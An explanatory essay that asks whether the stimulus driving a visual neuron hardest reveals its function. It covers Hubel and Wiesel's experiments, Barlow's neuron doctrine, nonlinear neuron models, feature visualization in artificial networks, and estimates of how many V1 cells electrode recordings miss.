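# Does the stimulus that drives a neuron hardest reveal what the neuron does?

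## How did the strongest stimulus come to stand for what a neuron does?

Visual neuroscience studies how nerve cells, or neurons, in the eye and brain respond to light. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Researchers usually summarise a neuron's response as its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Carandini, Demb and colleagues report in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that the cells carrying signals out of the retina commonly fire 10 to 20 spikes a second at rest and can briefly reach about 400. Because spikes are nearly uniform in size, an experimenter who wants to know what a neuron does has to vary the stimulus and measure how the rate changes. Researchers usually summarise the results by naming the neuron's preferred stimulus, which is the one that made it fire most out of all those tried. This is why some neurons are called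 "edge detectors" or "face cells". Vision scientists disagree about how useful the preferred stimulus is as a summary.

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus to primary visual cortex (V1), and then to other areas, including V4, a mid-level visual area, and inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to objects and faces. A neuron in this pathway responds to light in only part of the visual field. Its receptive field is that part, together with the pattern of light within it that changes the neuron's firing. A tuning curve plots the neuron's average firing rate against one property of the stimulus that an experimenter varies, such as the orientation of a bar. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call a neuron "tuned" if its response is strongest at one value of the property and declines steadily away from it. That value is the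 "preferred" one.

### How Hubel and Wiesel searched for the best stimulus

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, at Johns Hopkins, set out to study the cortex with a method Stephen Kuffler had used on the retina. Kuffler had shone small spots of light on the retina and found that its output cells have a round central region and a surrounding ring with opposite effects on firing. In the cortex, the spots had almost no effect on cells. Hubel's Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), describes a nine-hour recording in which the first three or four hours led nowhere. Then, as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument, the cell "went off like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot. It fired only when the shadow lay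 within a narrow range of orientations, which Hubel described as "what the cell wanted."

Hubel and Wiesel published their first account of cortical cells in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), and a fuller one in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). For the 1962 study, they anaesthetised forty cats, paralysed them to keep the eyes still, and placed each in front of a screen 1.5 metres away. They pushed a tungsten microelectrode slowly through the cortex while continually showing patterns of light on the screen, so that they could also find cells that were silent at rest. Such a search still favours some cells over others, as later critics pointed out. When they had isolated a cell, they located its receptive field and varied the shape, position, orientation and speed of the stimulus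 until they found what drove the cell best, which occasionally took several hours.

They found the best stimulus in different ways for different cells. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as "simple", and for many of these they could map the receptive field with small spots of light, marking where light raised the firing and where it lowered it. The two kinds of region lay side by side with straight borders. The effects of light added up within a region and cancelled when light fell across both kinds, so they could work out the best stimulus from the map. For a cell with a narrow excitatory strip, it was a slit of light just large enough to cover the strip. Tilting the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. The same map also predicted, at least roughly, how these cells responded to other shapes.

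The remaining 70 cells, the "complex" ones, could not be mapped this way. Small spots had no effect or gave mixed responses all over the field, so Hubel and Wiesel searched for effective stimuli by trial and error. One cell responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across, but its response fell off quickly when they widened the slit, the opposite of what the simple cells had led them to expect. Another responded weakly at best to anything they projected, but fired strongly when they put a black object, such as a piece of tape, against the bright screen. They would have recorded this cell as barely responsive to form if they had not tried the black object, because a preferred stimulus is only the best of those tested.

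Hubel and Wiesel warned that an experimenter who describes a cell by its most effective stimuli may over- or underestimate how complex those stimuli are, and that the functional description of the cell will then be imprecise too. They were somewhat reassured by a wiring scheme they called tentative. If a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position, a line of that orientation will drive it anywhere in its field.

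In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a 1959 study of single fibres in the optic nerve, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues had added a step to a similar search. They first looked for the stimulus that caused the largest activity in a fibre, then for the aspect of that stimulus that excited the fibre, such that changes in everything else made little difference. The term "preferred stimulus" leaves out this second step. A strong response to a dark moving disc, for example, does not by itself show whether the darkness, the movement or the curved edge is responsible.

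### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist who had also recorded from the frog's retina, turned findings of this kind into a theory. Barlow (1961) had listed three hypotheses about what the relay stations of the senses are for. He ranked as least sophisticated the hypothesis that they detect "passwords", patterns with key significance for the animal. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) described the frog's retinal cells as performing "feature extraction", and admitted that he had at first disbelieved much of the frog work.

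The full statement came in 1972, in a paper called "Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?" It put forward five principles that Barlow himself called speculative dogmas. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, a web page on Barlow's work, reprints them. In paraphrase:

1. To understand what the nervous system does, look at the interactions between cells, and at nothing larger or smaller.
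2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each sensory neuron's "trigger feature", the pattern that sets it firing, to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
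5. A high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow's fifth dogma interprets a neuron's firing rate as a measure of how certain it is that a particular feature is present. Suppose a cell fires at 60 spikes a second to a vertical bar and at 30 to a tilted one. On Barlow's reading, the lower rate means that a vertical bar is less certainly there, rather than giving information about the tilt. The cell then signals its feature most clearly at the top of its tuning curve, and every other response signals the same feature with less certainty.

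This is a stronger claim than anything a tuning curve shows. The experimenter presents the feature and measures how often the cell fires hard, which is $P(\text{high rate} \mid \text{feature})$. Barlow's certainty is the reverse quantity, $P(\text{feature} \mid \text{high rate})$, and the two can be far apart. Take some invented numbers. A cell fires hard on 90 per cent of the occasions when its feature is present, the feature is present in one image in a thousand, and other images make the cell fire hard 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

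$$P(\text{feature} \mid \text{high rate}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.08.$$

Most of the strong responses are then false alarms, even though its feature drives the cell more reliably than anything else does. If other images set the cell off only once in ten thousand times, the probability that the feature is present when the cell responds strongly rises to about 0.9. Barlow's fifth dogma therefore depends on his second. If few neurons are active at any moment and each is matched to its own pattern, false alarms will be rare and a high firing rate will mean what Barlow took it to mean. Whether cortex works like that during ordinary seeing is an empirical question.

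The vision theorist David Marr raised a different objection to the doctrine. In a passage of his book *Vision* that Information Philosopher also reprints, he agreed that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells are doing, but complained that Barlow had left out the computational theory, the account of what problem the system is solving. The passage Marr quotes from Barlow is broader than the feature-detector picture that people took from it. In it, Barlow calls for a description of both how a cell responds to influences from other cells and the activity by which it influences them. A preferred stimulus partly describes how a cell responds, but not how it influences other cells.

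### Why the preferred stimulus looked like the cell's meaning

In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) write that the most common interpretation of tuning curves is that the stimuli at the peak matter most to the neuron. They explain that this interpretation is appealing because high firing rates are the easiest to tell apart from background firing and noise. Researchers also rely on the strongest response in anatomy. V1 cells with similar orientation tuning lie together in columns, and researchers label each column by the orientation that evokes the most activity there.

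Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme also made it natural to describe a neuron's function by its preferred stimulus. If simple cells combine the round receptive fields of geniculate cells to detect lines, and complex cells combine simple cells to detect lines wherever they fall, then a list of the preferred stimuli at each stage looks like a list of the steps in a computation. Hubel and Wiesel also imagined a higher-order cell that would respond to a whole form regardless of its exact position, and others extended the idea to a cell that responds to one particular face. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, still present the feature detector as the traditional view of a sensory neuron and contrast their own results with it.

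### Three claims in the word "prefers"

A statement such as "this V1 cell prefers vertical edges" can carry any of these claims:

- **What drives the cell.** Vertical edges make it fire more than anything else the experimenter tried. This is a measurement, and it is as good as the search behind it.
- **What its responses tell an observer.** Someone who sees only the spikes can infer from a burst that a vertical edge is probably in the receptive field. This depends on what else makes the cell fire, and how often the animal meets it. It also leaves open what the observer could learn from middling and low rates.
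- **What later stages use its responses for.** Other neurons treat the cell's spikes as a sign of a vertical edge, and perception or behaviour depends on their doing so. This is a claim about the cell's function, and a recording from the cell alone cannot establish it. One would need to know which neurons receive the spikes and what they do with them, or what goes wrong when the spikes stop.

Observers in a laboratory can easily overlook the difference between their position and the brain's, because they know the stimulus and the brain does not. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* distinguishes a response's meaning for an outside scientist, which is its correlation with the stimuli that cause it, from what matters inside the brain, which is the further firing it sets off. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*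 adds that a representation can have a meaning only for something that receives it as input. For a V1 cell, the receivers are other neurons, which have no access to its tuning curve and each receive spikes from many other cells at the same time.

Hubel and Wiesel's discussion of complex cells shows how loosely the preferred stimulus constrains function. They wrote that what these cells mean for perception "can only be speculated upon", and they offered several possibilities. The cells might be a step towards recognising a form wherever it appears. They might serve the perception of movement, since a moving line keeps them firing as it crosses the field. Or they might keep signals steady while the eyes make their constant small movements. The cells might well do more than one of these things. All of them are compatible with the same preferred stimulus, a line or edge of a certain orientation,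 so measuring that orientation more precisely would not help to choose between them.

Few critics deny that oriented edges strongly drive some V1 cells. The dispute over preferred stimuli is therefore mostly about whether this shows what the cells' spikes convey and, further, what the brain does with them.

### The same inference in artificial networks

An artificial neural network for images consists of layers of simple computing elements. A unit is one of these elements or a channel of them, and its activation is a number that depends on the input image and on weights learned in training. Researchers who want to know what a unit does have explicitly adopted the physiologists' approach. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) open *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* with Hubel and Wiesel's cat and take the term "preferred stimuli" from neuroscience. Researchers can look for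 the image that activates a unit most by searching existing images or by synthesizing one, and *DORA* (2022) treats both as ways to explain the concept behind a neuron.

Researchers can search a dataset for the unit's top-activating examples, the images that activate it most, and they commonly look at the top nine. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a picture of a bird on a branch activates the unit, the picture does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The frog researchers' extra step addressed the same ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the top nine may show only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit strongly. One face-detecting unit, for example, responded to the faces of lions as well as people.

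Synthesis goes by the name of activation maximization. Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on image $x$. The aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr),$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The researcher usually starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The procedure may stop at a local peak, so it does not guarantee the best possible image. Without the penalty it often ends in fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly and looks like nothing at all, as happened with the "bell pepper" output of one classifier. To get pictures that people can read, researchers reward smoothness, jitter the image between steps, or restrict the search to the outputs of a second network trained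 to generate realistic images. The final picture thus reflects their choice of constraint as well as the unit.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) recommends synthesising stimuli because this separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with the cause. That is an advantage over using photographs, but it concerns only what drives the unit. Inferring the unit's function requires another premise, which *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) states openly when it says one can assume, "heuristically", that each neuron is responsible for extracting a certain feature. Under that assumption, an input that maximises the activation displays the feature. Without it, we know that the input drives the unit strongly, but not how it relates to the unit's function. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image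 synthesised to maximise a classifier's output for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the output for "impala" strongly as well, so the image may not show what is particular to the chosen unit.

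## When does a neuron's preferred stimulus determine its other responses?

A grey-scale image of $n$ pixels is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each giving how much lighter or darker a pixel is than the average grey. It is also a point in $n$-dimensional space. Wang and Ponce (2022) picture a neuron's response as a landscape over this space, with the firing rate as the height, so the preferred stimulus is the location of the highest peak. This location does not usually determine the neuron's responses to other images, but for one simple model neuron it does.

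### The linear neuron

This model neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r = w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i .$$

The list of weights $w$ is the neuron's linear filter. Doubling an image's contrast doubles $r$, so no image is best until the experimenter limits the images in some way. Theorists often fix the energy, which is the sum of the squared pixel values, or $\|x\|^2$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the filter, then

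$$r = \|w\| \, \|x\| \cos\theta .$$

With both lengths fixed, the response depends only on the angle $\theta$. It is largest at $\theta = 0$, when the image is a scaled copy of the filter, and every other response is $r_{\max}\cos\theta$. An image 60 degrees from the preferred one evokes half the maximum response, and an image at 90 degrees evokes none. Beyond 90 degrees $r$ is negative, which represents a drop below the resting level. The neuron's preferred stimulus and the strength of its response to that stimulus therefore determine all its other responses.

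The experimenter does not need to search for such a neuron's preferred stimulus. *Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft chapter of the textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience*, describes the standard shortcut, which is to show random noise and average the stimuli that came just before each spike. This average is proportional to the best linear filter.

The linear model approximately describes some real cells. Carandini and colleagues report that under certain conditions it predicts how cones, the photoreceptors for daylight vision, respond to noise. It fails for the ganglion cells that carry signals out of the retina, partly because a firing rate cannot fall below zero.

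Even a linear neuron's response is ambiguous when contrast varies. An image 60 degrees from the preferred stimulus in image space, with twice its contrast, evokes the same response. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* that a high-contrast pattern with no orientation can drive an oriented filter as strongly as an oriented pattern of medium contrast.

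### How the limits of the search shape the optimum

The preferred stimulus also depends on whether the experimenter fixes the stimulus's energy or its contrast. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, note that a striped pattern with fixed energy has to become fainter as it grows, whereas one with fixed contrast, as used in some experiments, can grow indefinitely without fading.

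If the screen limits each pixel to values between $-a$ and $a$, with no cap on energy, the linear neuron's best image sets every pixel with a positive weight to $a$ and every pixel with a negative weight to $-a$. Pixels with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are both white. The image shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes, so it no longer determines the neuron's other responses, even though the neuron is linear.

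DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, review a theorem they proved in 2008, which extends this dependence to layered networks. The theorem requires that each neuron's output rises with its input, that no layer has more neurons than the layer before it, and that the weight matrices are non-degenerate (no neuron's input weights are a weighted sum of those of others in its layer). Under these conditions, no image in the interior of the permitted range can be a peak. By the chain rule, the gradient of the firing rate with respect to the image is a product of positive slopes and non-degenerate matrices, which cannot be zero. Some small change to the image will therefore always raise the firing rate, so the best image must lie on the edge of the permitted range. If the experimenter caps the total power, the best image uses all of it. This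 fits the common finding that firing rises with contrast.

The theorem may apply even where later stages of the visual system have more neurons than earlier ones, as they often do. It concerns only the neurons that connect the recorded cell to the stimulus, and their number may shrink from layer to layer even where the whole population grows. It also covers any model that describes the cell's responses in this form, whatever the actual wiring.

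DiMattina and Zhang describe other response landscapes that an experimenter can mistake for a simple peak. On a ridge, all the stimuli along a line drive the neuron equally hard. On a saddle, the same stimulus produces the strongest response along one dimension and the weakest along another, so an experimenter who varied only the first would report a well-tuned neuron. Testing every stimulus is impossible, since ten values for each of 256 pixels would make $10^{256}$ images.

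### A threshold leaves the optimum alone and changes the rest

In a real neuron, a curve relates the filter's output to the firing rate. In the basic simple-cell model that Carandini and colleagues describe, this curve sets negative outputs to zero and squares the rest. A curve that never falls as its input grows cannot change the preferred stimulus, but it can change the size of the response to every other stimulus.

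Suppose three hypothetical neurons have the same preferred stimulus, and all images have the same energy. Let $c = \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between an image and that stimulus. Neuron A responds with $\max(0, c)$, neuron B with $\max(0, 2c - 1)$ and neuron C with $(1 + c)/2$.

| Angle from the optimum | $c$ | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
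| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

An experimenter who reported only preferred stimuli would give all three neurons the same label. Yet B does not fire for images more than 60 degrees from its optimum, while C fires at half its maximum even for images that have nothing in common with its optimum. Physiologists have measured raised baselines in real neurons too. The curves also differ in steepness, and Butts and Goldman note that nearby stimuli are easiest to tell apart where a tuning curve is steep.

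The bottom half of the table matters most, because nearly all images belong there. Suppose the preferred stimulus points along the first axis of the space, and pick another image of length 1 at random. Then $c$ is that image's first coordinate. The squares of the image's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so $c^2$ averages $1/n$. The average of $c$ itself is zero, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/16 for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. For a patch of that size, about 95 per cent of random images lie between 83 and 97 degrees from the preferred stimulus, whatever that stimulus is.

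Over such patterns, neuron A's average response is about 0.025 and neuron C's is 0.5, twenty times as much. Neuron B almost never fires, because it needs a value of $c$ eight standard deviations above the average. Although the three neurons respond alike to one image, their responses differ for almost all the others.

Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike, so the images vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and the angles spread out more than for random patterns. Berkes and Wiskott reduced their 256-pixel patches to 50 dimensions, but even then 95 per cent of random directions lie between about 74 and 106 degrees from any given direction.

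### Squaring and pooling: a ring of preferred stimuli

Neurons A, B and C at least rank images in the same order, apart from ties. Complex cells break even this. Hubel and Wiesel had suggested that a complex cell pools simple cells with the same orientation, and Adelson and Bergen turned the idea into the energy model in 1985:

$$r = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2 .$$

The filters $w_1$ and $w_2$ are striped patches with the same orientation and stripe width, but their stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. If we treat the filters as having length 1 and being at right angles, then any image $x = \cos\varphi \, w_1 + \sin\varphi \, w_2$ also has length 1, and its response is $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$ for every $\varphi$. The best stimuli form a ring, and moving once around it shifts the stripes through one full cycle.

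A search that stops at $w_1$ finds only one member of the ring. The cell also responds maximally to $w_2$, which is 90 degrees away, and to the photographic negative $-w_1$. A linear model based on $w_1$ would predict no response to $w_2$ and a drop in firing to $-w_1$. The noise method also fails, because an image and its negative drive the cell equally and cancel in the average. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, give complex cells as a prominent case in which a single filter fails. Researchers can recover several filters from such a cell by analysing how the stimuli before spikes vary together, instead of only averaging them.

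Berkes and Wiskott studied a wider class of neurons that includes the energy model:

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\mathsf T} H x + f^{\mathsf T} x + \text{constant} .$$

Here $f$ is a linear filter and $H$ is a table of weights for products of pairs of pixels. At very low energy, the linear part dominates and the best image looks like $f$. At very high energy, the best image is the leading eigenvector of $H$, the pattern that most increases the quadratic part. These two patterns can look completely different, so a neuron's preferred pattern can change with contrast. Berkes and Wiskott usually fixed the energy at a value typical of the inputs.

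Berkes and Wiskott tried their methods on model units trained on patches of natural images to give outputs that change slowly over time. Many of these units resembled complex cells. In one of them, the two largest eigenvalues of $H$ were 6.56 and 6.54, so its near-optimal stimuli formed an almost perfect ring. When they moved the image 90 degrees from the optimum in the direction that shifts the stripes, the response was still 99.6 per cent of the maximum. But in a direction that turns the stripes, the response fell below 80 per cent at 55 degrees. The angle from the optimum therefore no longer predicts the response unless the direction is also known.

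Another unit was excited by vertical edges in the bottom half of its field and inhibited by vertical edges in the top half. An edge running through both halves evoked only a weak response. The unit's preferred pattern lies in the bottom half and does not reveal the inhibition from the top half.

Researchers often fill such gaps by adding a list of invariances, the changes to a stimulus that leave the neuron's response unchanged. Berkes and Wiskott found that, strictly, there are no invariances at a true peak, because every small change lowers the response, except when the best stimuli form an exact ring. At almost any other image, a great many changes leave the response unchanged, but most have no simple interpretation. They therefore used the changes that lower the response least from its peak, and compared them with the same measure in random quadratic functions. By this test, 28 per cent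 of the candidates were significant, and the shift of the stripes was significant in all 50 units. Adding these changes describes a neuron much better than the optimum alone, but the description is accurate only near the optimum, and most images are far from it.

### Division by neighbours, and surfaces of equal response

In David Heeger's normalization model of V1, each neuron's response is its own filter output divided by the activity of its neighbours. Consider an invented neuron with filter $w$ whose neighbours respond to a pattern $v$ at right angles to it:

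$$r = \frac{\max(0,\, w \cdot x)^2}{1 + 4\,(v \cdot x)^2} .$$

Among images of length 1, $w$ still evokes the largest response, which is 1. Consider two other images, both 60 degrees from $w$. In one, the rest of the image is a pattern that does not drive the neighbours, and the response is $0.25$. In the other, the rest is $v$, so the divisor is 4 and the response is about $0.06$. A linear neuron would respond equally to both. Predicting this neuron's responses requires knowing its neighbours' filters as well as its own preferred stimulus.

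Equal-response surfaces describe all of these cases geometrically. Each surface contains all the images that evoke the same response, just as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. For a linear neuron, the surfaces are flat and perpendicular to $w$, because adding a pattern perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change the response. They stay flat after a threshold or any other output curve, because two images with the same filter output still produce the same firing rate. For the energy model, the contours in the plane of the two filters are circles.

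Gollisch and Herz show why telling two neurons apart can require combinations of stimuli. One of their model neurons adds two inputs and the other adds their squares. With suitable output curves, the two neurons respond identically to either input alone, at any strength. They differ only when both inputs are present. The combinations that produce equal responses then form straight lines for the first neuron and circles for the second. In an experiment, a computer can trace these equal-response curves by adjusting the stimulus after each response until the cell reaches a chosen firing rate.

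Paiton and colleagues used the same geometry to study inhibition between neurons. In their sparse coding network, each unit receives input in proportion to how well the image matches its filter. Active units then inhibit one another in proportion to how much their filters overlap, and a unit responds only if its remaining input exceeds a threshold. They measured 100 units in 600 planes each, with 900 images per plane. In nearly all the planes relevant to natural images, the surfaces curved away from the origin. Adding a pattern at right angles to the filter therefore weakened the response, whereas it would not have changed a linear unit's response.

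They also came close to directly testing how well the preferred stimulus describes a unit. They gave a linear network the same filters as the sparse coding network and showed both networks 100,000 patches of natural images. For each unit, they counted the patches that evoked at least half of its largest response. The sparse coding units had fewer such patches, and those patches were closer to the filter. Units with identical filters thus responded to different sets of natural images because of inhibition, which a picture of the filter does not show.

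Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016) propose in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons* that this kind of curvature accounts for many known nonlinear effects in visual neurons. Outward curvature makes a neuron more selective, and inward curvature makes it more tolerant, as when a complex cell responds to a line in several positions.

### When the optimum is enough

A preferred stimulus found at fixed energy is enough to describe a neuron if the neuron's equal-response surfaces are flat, its filter stays the same from one stimulus to the next, and the experimenter knows its output curve. The neuron's response is then $r = g(w \cdot x)$, and the preferred stimulus gives $w$ up to a scale. The experimenter can also measure the output curve $g$ by showing the preferred stimulus at a range of contrasts and in negative. At half contrast, neurons A, B and C would respond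 with 0.5, 0 and 0.75, so the experimenter could tell them apart.

In such a neuron, an image at 60 degrees to the preferred stimulus produces the same filter output as that stimulus at half contrast, so the two should evoke the same firing rate. If the rates clearly differ, at least one of the conditions fails.

The requirement that the filter stay constant is hard to meet. Carandini and colleagues describe a guinea pig retinal ganglion cell for which a model with a filter and an output curve captured 81 per cent of the variance in the response to new random noise of the same contrast. They expect such a model to degrade quickly if the contrast changes, because higher contrast makes the filter less sensitive and shortens the time over which it adds up light.

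An ideal complex cell can still be described briefly, with an output curve and two filters instead of one. Berkes and Wiskott judge that the optimal stimulus is "at least incomplete" as a description of a nonlinear neuron but extremely informative in practice. They add that the optimum may be an artificial pattern that the neuron almost never receives, and that other stimuli may then be more relevant to describing the neuron. A response to the optimum far outside the neuron's normal range would be a warning sign.

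## Which neurons do recordings miss?

Researchers can measure preferred stimuli and tuning curves only in the neurons they manage to record. Hubel and Wiesel showed patterns throughout their search for cells, but they could still miss a cell that did not respond to those patterns. If the recorded cells differ from the rest of V1, even a complete description of them may misrepresent the area.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in a 2004 book chapter, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, that researchers had adequately sampled about 40 per cent of V1 neurons. The 85 per cent in the title also depends on how well models predict the responses of the cells that researchers did record. Olshausen and Field revised the chapter as an article in 2005.

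### How an electrode search selects its cells

A microelectrode is a thin wire, insulated except at its tip, that picks up voltage changes outside nearby neurons. The experimenter pushes it through the cortex until the spikes of one cell stand out from the noise, and only then begins to test stimuli. Olshausen estimates that this method misses 50 to 60 per cent of cells because they fire too rarely for the experimenter to notice, 5 to 10 per cent because their spikes are too small at the electrode, and another 5 to 10 per cent because they do not respond to whatever the experimenter shows during the search.

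If no cell belonged to more than one of these groups, the losses would total 60 to 80 per cent, leaving 20 to 40 per cent of cells. If the groups overlapped only by chance, 32 to 45 per cent would be left (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5). Olshausen allows for some overlap and calls 40 per cent a generous estimate. Without the loss from low firing rates, at least 80 per cent of cells would remain, so the argument depends mainly on how often V1 cells fire.

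### What a firing threshold does to the sample

Olshausen illustrates this loss with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which the lowest rates are the most common. If the mean rate is $m$, the density at rate $r$ is

$$p(r) = \frac{1}{m}\, e^{-r/m}.$$

Suppose the experimenter notices only cells that fire more than $T$ spikes a second. Integrating from $T$ upwards gives the share of cells noticed and their mean rate:

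$$\int_T^\infty p(r)\,dr = e^{-T/m}, \qquad \frac{1}{e^{-T/m}}\int_T^\infty r\,p(r)\,dr = T + m.$$

If the cells' true mean firing rate and the threshold for noticing a cell are both 1 spike a second, the experimenter notices 37 per cent of the cells, and those noticed appear to average 2 spikes a second. In the table, the threshold stays at 1 and the true mean ranges from 0.16 to 4. Both extremes come from work on the brain's energy use.

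| True mean (spikes/s) | Cells noticed | Their apparent mean | Share of all spikes they fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 5 | 97% |
| 2 | 61% | 3 | 91% |
| 1 | 37% | 2 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.5 | 41% |
| 0.16 | 0.2% | 1.16 | 1% |

At a mean of 1, experimenters miss 63 per cent of V1's cells, but those cells fire only 26 per cent of its spikes. Later stages of the visual system receive spikes, which is a reason to count spikes instead of cells. But a cell that rarely fires could still matter a great deal if its spikes reliably mark a rare event.

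The recorded average is not enough to work out how many cells the experimenter missed. An apparent mean of 2 could come from a true mean of 1 and a threshold of 1, or from a true mean of 1.9 and a threshold of 0.1, in which case the experimenter detected 95 per cent of the cells. The argument therefore requires an estimate of the true mean rate that does not come from electrodes.

### How many spikes can the cortex afford?

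Olshausen based his estimate on the brain's energy supply. Each spike lets charged atoms, mostly sodium, leak into the neuron and into the neurons it contacts. Cells use ATP, the molecule that carries energy within them, to pump the sodium back out. If we know how much ATP the cortex makes and how much a spike requires, we can work out how many spikes the cortex can sustain.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) predicted that spikes take 47 per cent of the energy rodents' grey matter uses for signalling, and that the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons take another 34 per cent. They assumed a mean firing rate of 4 spikes a second. BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex* lists the resulting total as 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. Measurements in rats range from 33 to 50, so the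 estimate is compatible with a mean of 4 spikes a second. That rate would leave far fewer cells unnoticed than a mean of 1.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, ran the calculation in the other direction for human cortex, starting from the energy supply and solving for the firing rate. From measurements of glucose use, he estimated that the cortex makes about $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ molecules of ATP a minute. About half goes on pumping ions, and most of that half merely holds neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage. This leaves $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ molecules a minute for spikes. Dividing by the cost of a spike and by the number of neurons gives

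$$\frac{3.9 \times 10^{20}}{(2.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.9 \times 10^{10})} \approx 9.3 \text{ spikes per neuron per minute},$$

or about 0.16 a second. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, only 1 neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment. When Lennie set several of the uncertain quantities to values that make spikes cheap, the mean rose to 0.94, close to the figure of about 1 that Olshausen uses for primates.

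Visual cortex may be more active than the rest of cortex. Its glucose use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering display. Lennie calculated that this increase would support 0.8 spikes a second per neuron if the cells were silent at rest. If they averaged 3 spikes a second at rest, as 230 recorded cells in lightly anaesthetised macaques did, the mean under stimulation would be about 5. Lennie thought the lower figure more probable, partly because electrodes find spontaneously active cells easily. Since he was already assuming that recordings oversample active cells, his preferred figure is poor evidence that they do.

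Later work lowered the estimate of the energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, a ratio that came from the giant axon of the squid. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced it with a measured ratio of 1.24 for mammalian cortical cells, which cut the share of signalling energy spent on spikes from 47 to 21 per cent. The same correction would raise Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second only to about 0.22, because most of the energy he attributes to a spike is used in the neurons that receive it. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold transmitter, which would lower the estimated firing rate again.

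The rodent and human estimates may both be right. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. By Lennie's estimate, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's. With similar energy per neuron, human neurons would have to fire less often, so a rate measured in mice cannot be assumed to apply to monkeys or people.

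### Is there "dark matter" in the cortex?

Researchers can also compare the number of neurons near an electrode with the number they detect. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, a review of methods for assigning recorded spikes to individual cells, estimates that about a hundred neurons lie within 50 micrometres of an electrode, close enough to detect. Researchers usually identify fewer than ten of them. Some neuroscientists have compared the missing cells to dark matter and suggested that over 90 per cent of cortical neurons are silent.

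Besides silent neurons, the shortfall may come from the electrode damaging nearby tissue, the probe blocking electrical signals, or sorting software failing to separate cells with similar spikes. In *Silent Neurons* (2019), the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic was not convinced by a paper arguing that most neurons in the intact brain never fire.

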